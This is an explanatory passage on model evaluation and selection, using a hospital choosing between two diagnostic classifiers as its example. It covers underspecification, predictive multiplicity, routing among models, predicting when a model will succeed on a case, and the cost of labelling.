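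Models that tie on the usual test may also behave differently in new conditions. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test items. The 100 BERT copies that differed so much on sentences with shared words are one example. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photos and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions. Ten copies of a model for detecting eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera absent from their training data.

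If A and B are tied and site 2 is about to buy a new scanner, the hospital can test both models on images from that scanner. It can also compare their prices and speed. Li and colleagues describe two language models that had similar accuracy and cost on a customer service test but took an estimated 262 and 32 seconds to respond.

Tied models can also give the same person different probabilities. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) illustrates this with two models that make the same yes-or-no predictions, though one puts a person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40%. If someone later set the threshold at 20%, the models would give different predictions for that person.

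Researchers who compare training methods rather than finished models should treat larger gaps as ties. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add the variation between training runs to the usual standard error:

total standard error = √(standard error from the test cases² + SD of method 1's runs² + SD of method 2's runs²)

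If each method's accuracy has a standard deviation (SD) of one point between runs, the difference between two methods has an SD of at least 1.4 points, however large the test set. In their simulations, a lead of about one point was unreliable at any test size, and a convincing lead had to exceed three points. They took the one-point figure from small medical datasets and expect less variation on larger test sets. But *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs of a language model was roughly twice the ±3.4-point sampling error of its 1,000-item test.

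### Using more than one model

A hospital that can't decide between A and B could run both. As before, the table assumes that A and B share 10 misses and 20 false alarms, and that a miss is as bad as 10 false alarms.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 20 | 80 | 90% | 280 |
| Positive if either model flags the patient | 10 | 140 | 85% | 240 |
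| Positive only if both models do | 30 | 20 | 95% | 320 |
| A at site 1, B at site 2 | 13 | 52 | 93.5% | 182 |
| Always pick the model that is right | 10 | 20 | 97% | 120 |

Requiring both models to agree gives an accuracy of 95% but the highest cost, because it misses more patients. Using A at site 1 and B at site 2 has a much lower cost than using either model alone. This is a simple form of routing, or choosing a model for each case before running it. It works here because the hospital always knows where a patient is being treated.

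The 97% is a ceiling and not a forecast. Both models are right on 830 cases, and exactly one is right on another 140, so

accuracy = 83% + 14% × share of disagreements resolved correctly

Tossing a coin to settle the cases where the two models disagree would get half of them right and give 90% accuracy, the same as either model alone. The rule based on sites gets 75% of them right. Reaching 97% accuracy would require getting all of them right.

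The hospital could also have a doctor review the 140 cases on which the models disagree. Of the 860 diagnoses on which they agree, 30 would still be wrong. Lockfisch and colleagues tried a similar approach with groups of up to ten copies of a model that gave an answer only when they were unanimous. These answers were correct more often than those of single copies, but on chest X-rays the copies still agreed on many wrong answers.

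Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose a number that shows which people need such a review:

conflict ratio = number of models in the minority / number of models

This measure is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. Computing it doesn't require every possible model. On data about US defendants, retraining 500 models revealed conflicting predictions for 48% of people, while a complete search that covered over two million models revealed them for 52%. Those models were small decision trees, which take little compute to train. A hospital usually can't retrain a product it has bought, so it would have to compare products from different sellers.

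When models disagree, the choice of which prediction to use can also depend on which error does more harm. Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest risk score from any of their models, since an overestimate harms the prisoner. Compared with a single model of the same type, this reduced the false positive rate from 43% to 28% but raised the share of missed reoffenders from 17% to 31%. A hospital more concerned about missed cases would do the opposite and flag a patient if any of its models does.

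With three or more models, a majority vote is possible. Suppose a third model makes 100 errors and shares 30 with A and 30 with B. The majority is wrong whenever at least two models are, which happens on 30 to 90 cases, depending on how often all three fail together. The vote's accuracy is therefore between 91% and 97%. When the models' errors overlap more, voting can do worse than the best single model, as it did on the questions about Colombian law.

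### What routers achieve with language models

Language models differ greatly in price, so a good router could save money as well as reduce errors. Li and colleagues tested several routers on the same data. In one experiment, five routers chose among 20 small models on 15 datasets. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists these average accuracies for the same routers and their baselines:

| Way of choosing a model | Average accuracy |
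|---|---|
| At random for each question | 48.8% |
| Weakest of the five routers | 61.3% |
| Best single model for everything | 68.0% |
| Best router | 71.9% |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen with hindsight | 73.1% |
| A model that is right, whenever there is one | 91.6% |

The best router closed about a sixth of the gap between the best single model and the ceiling, and the weakest did worse than using one model for everything. The good routers did almost as well as picking the best model for each dataset, so they may mostly be learning which model suits which subject. A buyer could get much of that benefit from a table of each model's score by subject. On questions that at most three of the 20 models got right, two of the best routers were right only about 24% of the time.

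Li and colleagues also tested routers on 13 larger models, the best of which was GPT-5. The best router was 4% more accurate than GPT-5 in relative terms, so an accuracy of 50% would become 52%. A router could also match GPT-5 at 31.7% lower cost. Several routers neither beat GPT-5 nor matched it at a lower cost. The commercial router OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, though it chose from a different set of models. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the exact savings are out of date.

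Much larger figures are usually upper limits. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) calculates that an ideal router would make 54% fewer errors than the best single model, or match its quality at 85% lower cost. The "82%" in its subtitle is the reduction in errors if the system could make ten attempts at each question and a free, perfect judge picked the best answer. A buyer should compare a router with the best single model on questions that the router's developers didn't use to build it. The price should include the router itself and any second model it runs.

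### Predicting success on a single case

Routers struggle because it is hard to predict whether a model will get a particular question right. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) measured how well simple programs can do this from the question alone. The programs learned from each language model's results on one part of MMLU-Pro, then predicted its success on questions from another part.

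Pacchiardi and colleagues evaluate each language model together with its predictor. The user sets a tolerable error rate, such as 10%, and the score is the share of questions the system can accept without exceeding it. By this measure, a weaker model whose failures are predictable can be more useful than a stronger one that fails without warning. For example, if a self-driving system often misses pedestrians at night but never by day, people can use it only by day.

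In a test of 492 combinations of a language model and a predictor, most of the predictors did about as well as guessing, and the best had an AUC of about 0.7. Even the best combinations could accept far fewer questions with an error limit of 5% than with a limit of 20%. Performance was worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks that the predictors had not seen in training, and different combinations did best there.

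These baselines were deliberately simple, and the strongest language model in the study was GPT-4o, which is now old. Predictions based on the 18 demand scales held up better on unfamiliar tasks, so the wording of a question is probably not the best basis for prediction. People may not do much better than the baselines. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a study in which people were only slightly better than chance at predicting whether GPT-4 would answer correctly.

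A hospital that wants to use a model should test it on cases from a source that was not in the training data. If the model works only on cases like those it was trained on, it will be least reliable when the hospital switches to a new scanner.

### When one score is enough

Much of this work is unnecessary when a wrong choice is cheap to reverse. A team with forty versions of its own model can sort them by one score, keep the best few and examine only those. One score can also be enough for a final decision if all of the following are true:

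- The metric reflects how bad each kind of error is.
- The test contains roughly the same mix of cases as the planned use.
- The lead is larger than chance would explain, even allowing for the number of models compared.
- There is no group of cases on which a high error rate would be unacceptable.

A company that sorts customer emails by department may meet all four conditions. If the program sends an email to the wrong department, someone forwards it. The hospital doesn't meet the last condition and may not meet the second.

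The cost of a finer analysis depends mostly on who has to supply the correct answers. Running the models is often cheap. Li and colleagues collected about 160,000 answers from the larger models for $2,772, or less than two cents each, including roughly $500 for another model to judge some of them. Their questions already had answer keys or could be scored automatically, but a hospital has to pay doctors to label its cases. At two minutes per case, a doctor needs about 33 hours to label 1,000 cases, and the hospital may have to label more to check small slices.

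It can save most of this time if it only wants to know which of two models is better. When A and B give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the case can't affect the difference in accuracy or expected cost. A doctor therefore needs to label only the 140 cases on which the models disagree, which takes less than five hours. To find out how often both models are wrong, or whether either one meets a minimum recall, the doctor also has to label a random sample of the cases on which the models agree.

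Test cases are also limited, and the hospital needs fresh ones to confirm whatever it tuned or selected on the first 1,000. It should set some labelled cases aside at the start and use them once, to test the model it intends to buy.
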